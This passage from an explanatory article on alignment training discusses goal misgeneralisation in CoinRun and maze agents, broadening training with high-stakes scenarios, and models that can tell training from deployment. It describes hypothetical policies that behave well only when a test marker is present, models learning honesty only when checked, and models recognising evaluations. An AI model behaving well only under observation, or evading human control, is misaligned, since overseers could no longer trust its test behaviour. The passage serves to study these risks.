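| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The chosen reward function raised success by 12.6 points over the standard agent, and the new agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. But ACE trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, and the standard agent did not, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. ACE is also proprietary, and the company behind it ran the test itself, using only one game.

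Both methods require data from the new setting in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, and someone who can recognise the right goal. This is easy when the goal is a coin, but it would be much harder if the candidates were "give correct answers" and "give answers that the supervisor believes", because the supervisor would judge both the same way.

### Broadening the training set for alignment

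A 2026 proposal would train language models directly on the decisions that matter most. A model trained only on everyday conversations and small tasks has to extrapolate to much larger choices. The proposal would add generated scenarios in which the model could evade human control, could use great power, or has to reason about its own goals. These could be a small part of the training data, which would limit the cost.

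The training set can be broadened by adding new kinds of decision, which extends the range over which the model learns what to do, or by varying the setting, wording and length, which teaches it that these details should not affect the decision. Similarly, a vision model trained on forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four, but a fork with two tines or an unusual material would be harder to recognise. More photographs of ordinary forks from new angles would not help much with the number of tines.

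The CoinRun results support the general idea, since placing the coin randomly in a few levels taught the agent much more than adding more ordinary levels would have. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI also improved answers to questions that the documents did not match. But a language model's inputs vary in far more ways than the position of a coin, and nobody has a good understanding of which differences matter. A model might learn "be honest when someone can check" instead of "be honest", and both rules would lead to the same behaviour in most training examples.

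The developer has to anticipate the important decisions, know the right answer to each and make the scenarios convincing. The rest of training also has to be consistent with these scenarios. If most of training rewards a model for gaining power, a few examples in which the model declares that it would never seek power may stop influencing it when it later reasons about its goals.

### When the model can tell training from deployment

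All these methods need a situation in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. When the training distribution contained no levels that distinguished the two goals, PLR had none to select. ACCEL succeeded in that case only when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it make edits, such as moving the cheese, that could create these levels.

Even this may not be enough if a model can detect that it is in training. Suppose every training maze has a small mark on the wall and no real maze does. A policy that goes to the cheese when the mark is present, and to the corner otherwise, has zero regret in every training maze. Adding more marked mazes would not expose it, wherever the cheese is. The minimax theorem does not rule this policy out, because the adversary can choose only marked mazes.

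For a language model, the mark could be anything that makes a scenario look artificial. Some of the most important situations, such as a real opportunity to escape human control, are too dangerous to stage in full, so their training versions will always differ from the real situations. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such high-stakes scenarios and, as a side effect, to have made it more likely to recognise when it was being tested. Good behaviour in such tests is then weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

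More varied and realistic scenarios could be harder to distinguish from real use. Some models also suspect they are being tested during ordinary use and might behave well for that reason, but a developer cannot rely on this when a real decision is important. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI does, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding or constructing rare situations, but a more capable agent may also be better at noticing that a situation was constructed.
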